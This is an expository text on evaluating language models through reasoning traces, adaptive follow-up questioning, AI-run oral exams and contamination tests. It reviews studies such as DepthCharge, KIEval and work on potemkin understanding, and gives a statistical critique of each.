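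A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that common model designs can't run searches of unlimited length within that limit. Writing down intermediate results lets a model continue for as many steps as the search requires. They conclude that the written steps are the natural place to look for evidence of reasoning, especially since outside researchers often can't access a model's internal workings.

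One response to unfaithful traces is to measure faithfulness and try to improve it. An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing a step that the answer should depend on. In the recipe problem, an evaluator could replace "60 ÷ 4 = 15" with "60 ÷ 4 = 16" and let the model continue. A model that relies on the written result should now answer 40. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into traces in this way, measures the effect on what follows, and finds that a trace's causal role depends on the task's difficulty.

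If the model still answers 37.5 after a step in the trace is altered, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner would. An evaluator would have to check the continuation for a correction. If the model answers 40, this shows only that it can use the altered step. It may still have known the original answer before it wrote anything.

For validity, Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks wherever possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. This is practical and would expose many lucky answers. The theoretical argument is less helpful for interpreting an existing score. Some problems are too long to solve without intermediate steps, but a benchmark item may be short enough for a strong model to solve without writing out the steps, or familiar enough to recall.

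### Checking a trace as one would check a verbal report

*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) proposes treating a model's trace the way researchers treat a think-aloud transcript, as a claim to check against outside criteria. The immediate aim was to build a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each test item requires, but benchmark developers could adapt the procedure.

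Experts first list the skills that each item requires. The model then solves the item and labels every step with the skill it uses. The researchers look for skills that the model used, left out, only mentioned or added unnecessarily. When the labels differ from the experts' list, the researchers read the trace to find out why.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten variations on the problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. Each required four skills: borrowing, separating whole numbers from fractions, subtracting and simplifying. Three of the four models solved all ten and labelled every skill. GPT-4o mini solved only five, yet it labelled all four skills on eight. On six items that required fewer skills, all four models matched at least 95.8% of the target entries. A model that always listed all four skills would have matched 62.5%, so the models were not just listing every skill they had been told about.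 A model can evidently name the right operations in its trace but carry them out badly, so evaluators need to check the work as well as the labels.

Reading the disagreements was useful because they had several causes. Sometimes a model performed an operation but included it in a step with a different label. In other cases, the experts' table required a skill for a whole type of problem, even though the numbers in a particular problem made it unnecessary. An evaluator who only counted mismatches would have blamed the model for both.

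In a second study with 11 published items, Zhang and colleagues repeated each condition 100 times. On average, 41% of the entries in the skill table changed at least once. The tables varied even for models that answered nearly every item correctly, so a single trace may not be typical of how a model solves a problem.

The procedure doesn't assume a trace is faithful, which is an advantage. But the models labelled their own steps, and nobody coded them independently. The procedure also examines only the text, so if a model recalls an answer and then writes a textbook solution, the trace will match the experts' list perfectly. To detect this, an evaluator would have to combine the coding with a test of what determines the answer, such as planting a hint or altering a step.

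### One attempt at one problem

Even a valid and faithful trace records only one attempt at one problem. A sound solution to one of Akimitsu's original economics problems would not show whether the model could still solve the problem after he added an irrelevant passage.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how AI tutors analyse pupils' reasoning, gives a simpler example. Some pupils solve (−8) − (−5) by thinking "8 minus 5 is 3, and it's negative, so −3". The answer is correct, but they have misunderstood how to subtract a negative number. A pupil who understands it might turn the problem into −8 + 5, see that the result must be negative, and write the same line: "8 − 5 = 3, so −3". A teacher who reads that line can't tell the two pupils apart. If the teacher then asks for (−5) − (−8), the first pupil will answer −3 again, and the second will answer 3.

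## How adaptive follow-up questioning works

Follow-up probing means asking a test taker further questions about an answer to learn how they reached it or what else they can do. For example, a teacher might ask for (−5) − (−8) after a pupil correctly answers −3 to (−8) − (−5). The questioning is adaptive if each question depends on the previous answers. If the pupil says −3 again, the teacher might ask where the minus sign came from, and if the pupil says 3, the teacher can move on. When the test taker is a language model, another language model usually asks the questions, because people could not examine thousands of answers this way. This interviewer model sometimes scores the replies too.

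### Five types of question

Follow-up questions that ask for different things can test different rival explanations of a correct answer. In the earlier recipe problem, 2½ cups of cocoa serve 4 people. Suppose a model correctly answers that 60 people need 37.5 cups.

| What the question asks for | Example | Rival explanation it could test |
|---|---|---|
| A justification | Why did you divide 60 by 4? | The model guessed and has no method |
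| The same problem with a changed condition | What if 2½ cups served 6 people? | The model recalled the answer |
| An application of the concept | If 4 painters need 2½ days to paint a house, how long do 10 painters need? | The model followed a routine because the wording looked familiar |
| A defence against a challenge | Someone else divided 60 by 4 and got 15. Who is right? | The model has no grounds for preferring its answer |
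| More detailed facts | How much does a cup of cocoa weigh? | The model knows little beyond what it has already stated |

A good justification would be that 60 ÷ 4 gives the number of batches. A model that guessed blindly might not be able to explain this. But the explanation comes after the answer and, like a pupil's, may not describe how the model reached that answer.

Changing a condition is a better test of recall. If 2½ cups serve 6 people instead, the answer becomes 25. Nwadike and colleagues describe memorisation as near-exact retrieval that typically works only if the wording has changed little, so a model that has only memorised the item should get the changed question wrong. The interviewer can also reverse the original problem and ask how many people 50 cups would serve (80), or leave out how many people 2½ cups serve. Without that number the problem has no answer, and a model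 that still says 37.5 has probably taken it from memory.

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with nine questions of this kind about each mathematics problem. One question redefines a concept, for example by stating that a triangle's area is four times the sum of its sides, which can catch a model that applies the usual formula out of habit. Another scrambles the words within each clause. If the model still gives the original answer, *CogMath* treats that as a sign of recall. This is less convincing, since a capable reader can often unscramble a sentence. The questioning is not adaptive, because the nine types stay the same whatever the model replies.

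GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, solved 95.4% of the school problems in one benchmark but passed all nine follow-ups on only 67.1%. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because a model that passed each follow-up 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all nine only 63% of the time.

The painters in the table need one day, because more painters take less time. A model that repeats the cocoa routine will divide 10 by 4, multiply by 2½ and answer 6¼ days. Such questions can expose a gap between stating an idea and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed when they then had to classify, produce or edit examples.

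The correct response to the challenge is that 15 is the number of batches, not cups. A model might change its answer because training has made it agreeable, or keep it out of habit, so the reason it gives is more informative than whether it changes its answer. The weight of a cup of cocoa has no bearing on proportions, and questions about further facts like this are useful mainly when the claim is about knowledge, such as the claim that a model knows medicine.

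An adaptive interviewer can combine these types. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses requests for reasons, changed conditions and additional facts. If the model answers 25 to the changed recipe, the interviewer can go on to the painters. If it repeats 37.5, the interviewer can ask how many people 2½ cups now serve, to check whether the model missed the change. Even a correct reply leaves some doubt about the original answer, because the model may have recalled 37.5 and still be able to work out 25.

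### Oral examinations by voice

Universities have long used such questions in oral exams, and teachers have a new reason to hold these exams now that chatbots can write a student's coursework. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a New York University course on managing AI products. The students handed in thoughtful, well-argued project analyses, but when their teachers questioned them in class, many could not explain a single decision in their own work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos don't say how many, but they found the gap between the students' written work and their explanations too consistent to attribute to nerves.

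They therefore built an oral exam that AI agents conduct, and used it as the final for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. One agent checks the student's identity. Another asks about the student's own project, including the choice of data, the modelling decisions and the ways the product could fail. A third discusses a business case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second.

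Three models from different companies then grade the transcript on five criteria, each worth up to four points, and quote the passages that support their scores. They read one another's assessments and revise their own before a final model decides the grade. In the autumn, all three gave the same score on 29% of the criteria before this exchange and 74% after it. In the spring, the figures were 49% and 86%. Some of the increase may be due to conformity, since each model had seen the others' scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also stress that agreement shows consistency and not correctness, which they would need blinded human experts to establish.

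A change between the two terms is modest evidence that the scores reflected what students knew. In the autumn, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic that had received little class time. The teachers spent more time on it in the spring, and the average rose to 2.70. However, the exam software had also changed. The agents asked several questions at once in 11% of their question turns, down from 31%, which made the exam easier to follow.

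Grading cost about $0.29 per exam in the autumn and $0.96 in the spring, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. Without the subscription's allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Two human examiners at $25 an hour each would cost about $21 for a 25-minute exam. Most students who answered a survey agreed that the exam had tested their actual understanding (70% and 66%), but most also found it more stressful than a written exam (83% and 63%).

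Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that rehearsed answers break down within one or two follow-ups, and that a student who can rehearse well enough to answer any follow-up has learned the material. The argument is persuasive for students because someone who had no part in a project will struggle to invent consistent reasons for the decisions behind it. It applies only partly to language models, which may know the material and still have used a shortcut to reach the original answer.

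### Keeping the rubric from the interviewer

An interviewer with access to the correct answer may reveal some of it. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tried to prevent this in a typed exam at the University of Illinois by dividing the work between two agents. The student talks only to the interviewer, which has access to the conversation but not to the rubric or reference answers. A hidden evaluator, which has both, updates the grades after each student message and sends the interviewer an instruction, such as to ask the student to elaborate or to move on to another topic.

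Each question asks students to explain an idea, defend a position or reflect on how their views have changed. The grade depends on how much help a student needs. For example, one item asks how the Turing test works. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine. A student who names all three participants after a general prompt earns full credit. If the interviewer has to ask who takes part, the student earns only partial credit, and repeating what the interviewer has said earns nothing.

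Before using the exam, Challen and Zilles tried it on language models playing students. A model playing an ignorant student could reveal its own knowledge of the Turing test, so they made up a scientific method, the "Korvath Procedure", and told each simulated student only as much about it as that student was supposed to know. The trial was a known-groups test, which checks an instrument on test takers whose true condition is known in advance. All 11 simulated students received the intended grades, including six that tried to trick the system. But Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it behaved as they wanted, so this result is weak evidence of how it would grade other kinds of student.

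The exam then ran in a course with 11 students, as ungraded practice and a trial exam, at a median cost of $0.27 per attempt. An audit after the term found that the grading had been too lenient. The evaluator had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but a model from another company that read the complete transcripts gave it to only two. When the original model read the complete transcripts, its grades also differed from the original ones about two-thirds of the time. The leniency therefore came mainly from grading turn by turn, which had often given full credit for points that students made only after detailed prompting.

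Challen and Zilles then simulated a student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. Although the rubric was hidden, the evaluator included terms from the reference answers in its instructions, so the interviewer's questions gave the student the help that the rubric was meant to penalise. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the evaluator's running grades only to steer the conversation, and to base the final grade on a separate reading of the whole transcript.

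### DepthCharge

Evaluators can also pursue a model's answers into ever finer detail. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, does this automatically for any subject with facts that the system can look up. It works as follows:

1. The system divides a topic into branches, such as the causes, symptoms and types of influenza.
2. For each branch, it searches for a fact it can verify, using Wikipedia at first and professional or scientific sources later.
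3. It turns the fact into a question and puts the question to the model.
4. An evaluator model checks whether the reply contains the fact.
5. If it does, the system picks out a concept the model mentioned, such as a class of influenza drugs, and returns to step 2 with that concept. A wrong reply ends the path.

Each round of questions is one level of depth. The system asks 30 questions at every depth and divides them among the surviving paths, so if ten paths survive, each gets three. Depths one to three cover common knowledge, four to six cover textbook knowledge, and seven to nine cover what a practitioner would know. Later depths cover specialist knowledge and then recent research.

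Let A(d) be the share of correct answers at depth d. Cumulative survival is the product of these shares:

S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d).

Expected Valid Depth (EVD) adds up survival over all D depths that the test reaches:

EVD = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D).

Sheppert illustrates this with a small example. A model answers 4 of 5 questions correctly at depth 1, 2 of 4 at depth 2 and 1 of 2 at depth 3. Survival is 0.80 at depth 1, 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 at depth 2 and 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 at depth 3. The EVD is 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.40. In the full test, questioning stops once survival falls below 0.20.

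Sheppert tested five commercial models, which the paper calls A to E, in four subjects.

| Subject | Highest EVD | Lowest EVD |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 7.55 (model A) | 3.52 (model E) |
| Constitutional law | 6.94 (model D) | 3.62 (model E) |
| Quantum computing | 6.21 (model D) | 3.45 (model E) |
| Ancient Rome | 5.36 (model B) | 4.07 (model E) |

No model came first in every subject. Model D came first in two but fourth in medicine, so someone choosing a model for a hospital would learn little from a model's result in law.

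Overall accuracy varied only from 73% to 87%, while EVD varied from 3.45 to 7.55. Sheppert takes this as a sign that EVD reveals differences that accuracy hides. But much of the wider spread comes from the multiplication used to calculate EVD. A model that answered 90% correctly at every depth would have an EVD of about 7, and one that answered 80% correctly would have an EVD of about 3. The breakdown by type of knowledge is more informative. Accuracy was 92% to 100% on common knowledge, 52% to 84% on textbook knowledge and 17% to 77% on professional knowledge.

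To check the scoring, Sheppert had three evaluator models judge the same 100 answers. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 82% to 90% of them, and all three agreed on 77%. The tested models ranked in the same order whichever evaluator's judgements Sheppert used. But the 100 answers covered 20 combinations of model and subject, an average of five each, so this is a weak test of the rankings.

The results are also less precise than they may seem. Sheppert's text gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence) for a model that answers half of 30 questions correctly, but a table in the paper implies about 17. The larger figure is correct, and a margin of 12 points would require more than 60 questions.

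Some of the results also don't fit the method as Sheppert describes it. Model D correctly answered 49% of the professional questions on constitutional law. With 30 questions at each of the three professional depths, survival across them could be at most 0.49³, or about 0.12, even if the model had made no earlier mistakes. Questioning should therefore have stopped by depth 9, but the paper reports that it reached depth 11. The same problem affects models A and C in this subject. Either the number of questions varied or the system calculated survival differently, so small differences in EVD deserve little weight.

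An EVD also cannot be interpreted without knowing the settings. Model A's EVD in medicine was 7.55 with three depths per level of difficulty, 2.51 with one, and 12.18 with five.

Even without these problems, DepthCharge could not show whether a correct answer came from a shortcut, because its later questions are harder by design. Suppose a model correctly states that viruses cause influenza but cannot name the mutations that make them resistant to a particular drug. Naming the mutations takes more specialised knowledge, and many people who understand why influenza is a viral disease could not do it either. The failure therefore shows a limit of the model's knowledge, but not that its first answer was a guess or a memorised phrase.

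Success is just as ambiguous, because all the questions ask for facts and a model can recall facts at any depth. Sheppert accepts this and argues that a model trained thoroughly on medical literature should do well on medical questions. That is reasonable if the construct is medical knowledge, but testing for a shortcut requires a question like the changed recipe, where the memorised answer is wrong and dividing by 6 is as easy as dividing by 4.

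### Adjusting the difficulty and giving hints

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) can make its questions easier or harder, unlike DepthCharge, which only makes them harder. It first gives the model three questions from an existing benchmark, then asks up to three rounds of follow-ups. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question was easy, 1.5 if it was medium and 2 if it was hard. An average of 0.5 or less leads to an easy follow-up, an average above 1 to a hard one, and anything in between to a medium one. Questions without a difficulty label count as medium, so a model that gets two of three unlabelled questions right averages 1 and receives a medium question next.

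JudgeAgent also builds a network of related concepts from the benchmark's reference texts and uses it to choose what to ask about. In one case, after a model missed a question about an abdominal injury, the follow-ups covered several related injuries. The model failed whenever an injury to the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine) came up, which showed the gap more precisely than the original wrong answer could have.

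Shi and colleagues tested such diagnoses by giving each model written advice based on its interview and asking the original questions again. GLM4-Flash, a relatively weak model, improved from 80.1% to 92.8% on a medical benchmark. Advice based only on its original answers raised its score to 86.5%, so the follow-ups evidently made the advice more useful. But GPT-4.1, a stronger model, wrote the advice and may have included some of its own medical knowledge, so the gain does not prove that the diagnoses were correct.

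In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues use an interviewer that helps a model after it fails. They divided each of 55 programming tasks into requirements that depend on one another, such as loading a dataset, cleaning it and training a model on it. A program that cannot load the data fails every later requirement, even if the model that wrote it could have met them. The interviewer, which sees a reference solution, gives the model a hint to get it past the failure so that the later requirements can be tested.

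With hints, OpenAI's o4-mini went from meeting 50.6% of the requirements on average to 58.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6% and the much older GPT-3.5 from 35.5% to 6.6%. Poor hints probably don't explain these losses, because human experts rated a sample of the hints 4.3 out of 5 on average. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that the weaker models had trouble using feedback over several rounds, so the final scores measure the ability to use feedback as well as programming skill.

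This method is mainly useful for explaining wrong answers. Every model improved most on requirements involving datasets and the software environment, where it may have lacked a detail such as the location of a file. A hint that supplies the detail can show whether the model can otherwise do the task, but it can also give away too much of the solution. One hint named the exact dataset, function and settings to use. A model that meets the requirement after that hint has shown that it can follow instructions, and it would earn at most partial credit under the Illinois rubric.

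## Whether follow-up questions tell understanding from shortcuts

An evaluator learns nothing from even a searching follow-up question if models that used a shortcut answer it as well as models that didn't. As with the original answer, how much a reply shows depends on how often each kind of model answers correctly.

Suppose a model has answered an item correctly. Let p be the probability, before any follow-up, that the answer came from the intended construct and not from a shortcut. Let a be the chance that a model passes the follow-up if it used the construct, and b the chance if it used a shortcut. By Bayes' rule,

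P(construct | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

P(construct | fail) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

In an invented case with p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875, and a failure lowers it to 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25. Other pass rates give quite different results from the same p.

| Pass rate if construct used | Pass rate if shortcut used | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
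|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.56 |

A pass therefore supports the construct only if a is greater than b. When shortcut users pass 80% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence of the construct. The bottom row describes a question so difficult that half of the models that used the construct also fail it. Passing it is strong evidence for the construct, but failing it is only weak evidence against it, a problem shared by the deepest questions in DepthCharge.

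### Why more questions may add little

Asking several weak questions might give stronger evidence than asking one. If models that understand pass each question 90% of the time and models that use shortcuts pass 30% of the time, two passes would raise the probability of understanding from 0.7 to 0.95, and three would raise it to 0.98. These figures assume that the results are independent among models that reached their answers in the same way.

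A shortcut user's results on different follow-ups often won't be independent. Suppose shortcut users pass 30% of the time because a third of them could have solved the problem but remembered the answer instead. That third passes each follow-up 90% of the time, like the models that used the construct, and the rest always fail. After one pass, the probability that a model used the construct still rises to 0.875. But that pass also rules out every shortcut user that can't solve the problem, and those that remain pass as often as the models that used the construct, so further passes leave the probability at 0.875.

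Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Follow-ups add more evidence if they would catch different shortcuts. In the recipe problem, changing the number of people tests whether the model memorised the answer, and offering several options with fractions tests whether it picked the only option with a fraction. Changing the number of people a second time adds less, because it tests nearly the same thing as the first change.

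The interviewer's own mistakes can be correlated too. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as an interviewer and calculated that, if its mistakes were independent, the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout would fall by about 9% at the second turn and 18% at the third. It actually fell by 1.6% and 4%. The mistakes were concentrated in fewer interviews than expected, so asking more questions in those interviews would not reliably correct them.

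### Why known groups matter

Nobody can work out a and b by reading the questions. Testing ordinary models isn't enough either, because nobody knows which of their correct answers came from shortcuts. Kim and colleagues' interviewer asked six models to justify their correct answers to competition mathematics problems, and the models passed between 82% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o's 99% could mean that nearly all its correct answers rested on understanding, or that a model can recall an answer and still justify the steps.

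A known-groups test avoids this problem. Researchers train some models on the test items and others without them, question both groups in the same way, and measure how often each group passes. This is the strongest evidence available on whether a method of questioning works, because the researchers know which models were trained on the items and don't have to rely on anyone's impression of the replies. Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence, since a fluent explanation of a memorised answer could fool both the judges and the grading model.

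The comparison is fair only if the groups differ in nothing else that affects the interview. Training on test items can also make a model worse at conversation, so a low interview score might reflect poorer conversation rather than memorised answers.

### Contaminated models in conversation

In *KIEval*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to expose memorised answers through conversation. An interviewer model starts from a benchmark item and the tested model's answer, then asks new questions about the same knowledge for up to five rounds. An evaluator model rates each reply for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and can end a conversation that has gone badly wrong. The total score is out of 100 and gives early replies more weight. In a five-round conversation, the first reply counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. GPT-4 was both interviewer and evaluator.

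For the known-groups test, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on the same collection of chatbot conversations. One version's training included no test items. The other two were also trained on the questions and answers of ARC-Challenge, a school science test, one before the conversation training and the other as part of it. The table includes Meta's own chat version for comparison.

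| Model | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| No test items | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test items during conversation training | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test items before conversation training | 76.8% | 51.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 57.8% | 77.9 |

The two contaminated models had the highest benchmark scores and the lowest conversation scores, so the method ordered the groups correctly. It also caught contamination that a statistical test missed. The test, which looks for text that is unusually predictable to a model, detected the items that one model had learned before conversation training (0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but not the items that the other had learned during it (0.54).

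Memorising answers should not by itself make a model worse than an otherwise identical clean one. Conciseness fell by 13 and 22 points in the two contaminated models and relevance by 12 and 19, while factual accuracy fell by only 9 and 11. The contaminated models' answers tended to go off topic or repeat themselves. The declines look partly like damage from the extra training.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues supports that suspicion. They trained a clean model on 80 examples from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed the same, but its conversation score fell from 62.6 to 57.5, about half as much as the score of the model that learned the science items during conversation training. Meta's chat version also scored nearly 12 points higher than the clean model, although the researchers had given neither model the test items. Differences in conversation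 training can therefore matter as much as contamination.

The same problem arises when the method suggests that a particular model is contaminated. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, had a higher average accuracy than GPT-3.5 across five benchmarks (75.4% against 72.1%) but a much lower conversation score (74.3 against 92.1), so Yu and colleagues suspected contamination. However, Yi-6B also had the lowest MT-Bench score of the seven models they compared, so it may just have been poor at conversation. Nobody knew whether it was contaminated, so the result can't confirm the suspicion.

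KIEval's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings by three of the paper's own authors, who rated replies from 100 conversations. This supports the claim that the evaluator recognises a good reply, but it doesn't establish that a poor reply comes from a model that memorised the item.

The experiment has two further limits for estimating a and b. Yu and colleagues report average scores for one model per condition but not how much the scores of individual conversations overlapped, so we can't calculate how often one interview would misclassify one answer. The scores also combine the opening question with the later ones, so we can't tell what the adaptive part contributed.

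### How much came from changing the question

Kim and colleagues ran a larger known-groups test as part of *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*. They trained two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, in seven ways each. Three of the seven used only practice problems, and four included the test items of MATH, a set of competition problems.

GPT-4o then modified the test questions. It replaced numbers with unknowns or left out details, so that a memorised answer would no longer be right. One question gives 1.5 cups of flour for a two-pound cake and asks how much two five-pound cakes need. The modified version replaces 1.5 with y, which changes the answer from 7.5 cups to 5y cups.

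| Models | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on modified questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, clean | 8% | 5% |
| OLMoE, contaminated | 73% | 11% |
| Zephyr, clean | 8% | 2% |
| Zephyr, contaminated | 47% | 11% |

(These are averages of the individual results. The paper prints 69% and 42% for the contaminated models on the original questions, which does not match its own figures.)

The modification reduced the contaminated models' advantage from 65 percentage points to 6 for OLMoE, and from 39 to 9 for Zephyr. Kim and colleagues did not compare the two groups on follow-ups, so the whole reduction came from changing the first question. The experiment is good evidence for changing the conditions of a problem, but it does not show that an adaptive interview adds anything to that.

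Making a total score fairer is also easier than judging one answer. To use the modified question as a follow-up, an evaluator needs to know how often a model that solves the original also solves the modified version. The published figures give only an upper limit on this rate, which assumes that models never solved a modified question after missing the original. The rate was at most 15% for contaminated OLMoE and at most 67% for clean OLMoE. For Zephyr, the limits were 24% for contaminated models and 29% for clean ones. The clean Zephyr models solved so few problems that their figure is unreliable, but it illustrates the risk that a model may fail the modified version only because that version is too hard.

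The rest of the study used ordinary models, with GPT-4o as the interviewer. Four of the researchers checked samples of the interviewer's work and accepted 89.5% of its modified questions, 85.8% of its feedback and 93.8% of its follow-up questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller interviewer, the rates were only 73%, 58% and 62%. The reliability of these interviews therefore depends heavily on the interviewer, and a flawed question can make a model fail even when it understands the problem.

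Repeated interviews gave fairly similar scores on factual questions. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 2.4 percentage points for the first answer and 0.8 by the fifth interaction. On mathematics, it rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points, mainly because feedback on hard problems only sometimes led to a correct answer. With feedback, GPT-4o's score on the modified mathematics questions rose from 44% to 64% over three attempts, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 25% to 55%. These gains show that a model can correct itself with help, but they don't show how it reached its first answer.

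### A better design for newer models

Both known-groups tests are now mainly of historical interest. Their models were small, and the clean ones solved fewer than one in ten of the MATH problems. A leading model of late 2026 can discuss school science at length whether or not it has memorised a particular item. Even if it used a shortcut, it would probably pass most follow-ups, so b is likely to be much higher than in 2024.

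Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models that would allow a cleaner test, although they built them to study memorisation rather than interviews. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus material that included items from MMLU and other benchmarks. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and they found no loss of general ability.

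An interviewer could question one of these models about items it saw 256 times and items it never saw. Any damage from training would affect both sets of answers, so a difference in pass rates would be much easier to interpret than the differences in KIEval. However, the largest of these models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. The pass rates might not apply to a stronger model that can solve most of the items without having seen them.

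### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Other researchers have tested whether models can state an idea without being able to apply it. They don't know how the models reached any particular answer, but their results show how little some follow-up questions reveal.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they could answer those questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

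"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a correct definition as evidence that a person understands a concept, then tests whether models can use the concept. It draws its concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The overall failure rates were 55% for classifying examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them. The 55% is on a scale where 100% means guessing, so the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two figures are plain error rates, and they varied widely between models. On producing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

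In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't. Nearly all the models' definitions were correct, so asking for a definition does little to separate models that can use a concept from models that can't. In the calculation above, a and b are both close to 1.

The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so only 1.5% of the time. In a different automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. They disagreed with themselves 31% of the time on average, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. The paper presents this rate as a lower limit on misunderstanding,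 but calculation errors can also cause disagreements.

The main weakness is the lack of a human baseline. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers reply to a similar worry with examples of mistakes that they think no competent person would make. Some of these are persuasive, but examples can't establish how often people would fail the same tasks. The post itself concedes that the human rate is probably below the models' rate. (It also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, although only the classification rate needs this.)

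Some of the items are also questionable. For the concepts from psychology, the researchers collected 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label the biases in them. People can disagree about whether a short comment shows, say, the sunk cost fallacy, so a model that disagrees with the label may understand the fallacy but read the comment differently.

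The paper's formal definition of understanding is also stricter than the ordinary one. Under the formal definition, a model that gets even one case wrong has misinterpreted the concept. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haiku. In ordinary use, someone who understands a concept can still make occasional mistakes, but not fail 40% of the time. A fair standard would compare models with people who had given equally good definitions.

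In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had each model explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions based on its explanation, and later answer them without seeing the explanation. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each concept had five questions in four different wordings.

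The models generally scored lower on their own questions than on MMLU-Pro, with the largest drops in subjects where they had done best, such as biology and psychology. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret this as a gap between explaining and comprehending. They also suggest that the method could rank models without an outside test. In their abstract, they call the correlation with MMLU-Pro strong, but it was only 0.36, so one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

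Bad questions are a bigger problem here than in the potemkin study, because the same model writes the questions and the answer key. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept that ambiguous questions can lower the score. They argue that the score still measures whether a model's knowledge is consistent, but a model may know the subject well and still write a bad question. A better model might also lower its own score by writing harder questions.

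The models' answers to different wordings support this concern. Across the four versions of a question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 1.1 different answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 1.6, so the wrong answers were mostly stable. A stable wrong answer could reflect a real misconception, but an incorrect answer key would produce the same pattern.

Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and o3-mini differed in how well they judged their own examples, which suggests that some of these failures can vary greatly between kinds of model. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's models. The warning about definitions probably still holds, since newer models are unlikely to be worse at reciting them.

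### Having the construct and using it

A passed follow-up can support two conclusions, that the model has the construct, meaning it can solve problems of this kind, and that it used the construct to answer this item. A model may have the construct without using it, since it may be able to solve a leaked problem but answer it from memory.

In the earlier leakage example, a model worked out 36 answers and recalled 40. Since it could solve 60% of such problems unaided, it could also have worked out 24 of the answers it recalled. A perfect test of whether it can solve each problem would accept 60 of the 76 answers and reject 16. With 60 accepted answers on 100 problems, the test would correctly estimate the model's ability at 60%. But an evaluator who concluded that the model had worked out all 60 would be wrong about the 24 it recalled.

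The first conclusion is usually enough to predict how a model will handle new problems, while the second matters for claims about how the model reached the original answer.

Most follow-ups bear mainly on the first conclusion.

| Result of the follow-up | Does the model have the construct? | Did it use the construct on this item? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a good justification | Some support | Weak support, since the account comes afterwards |
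| It solves a changed version or a new application | Strong support | Little support |
| It repeats the old answer to a changed version | Some evidence against | Evidence of recall |
| It gives a different wrong answer to an equally easy version | Evidence against | Some evidence against |

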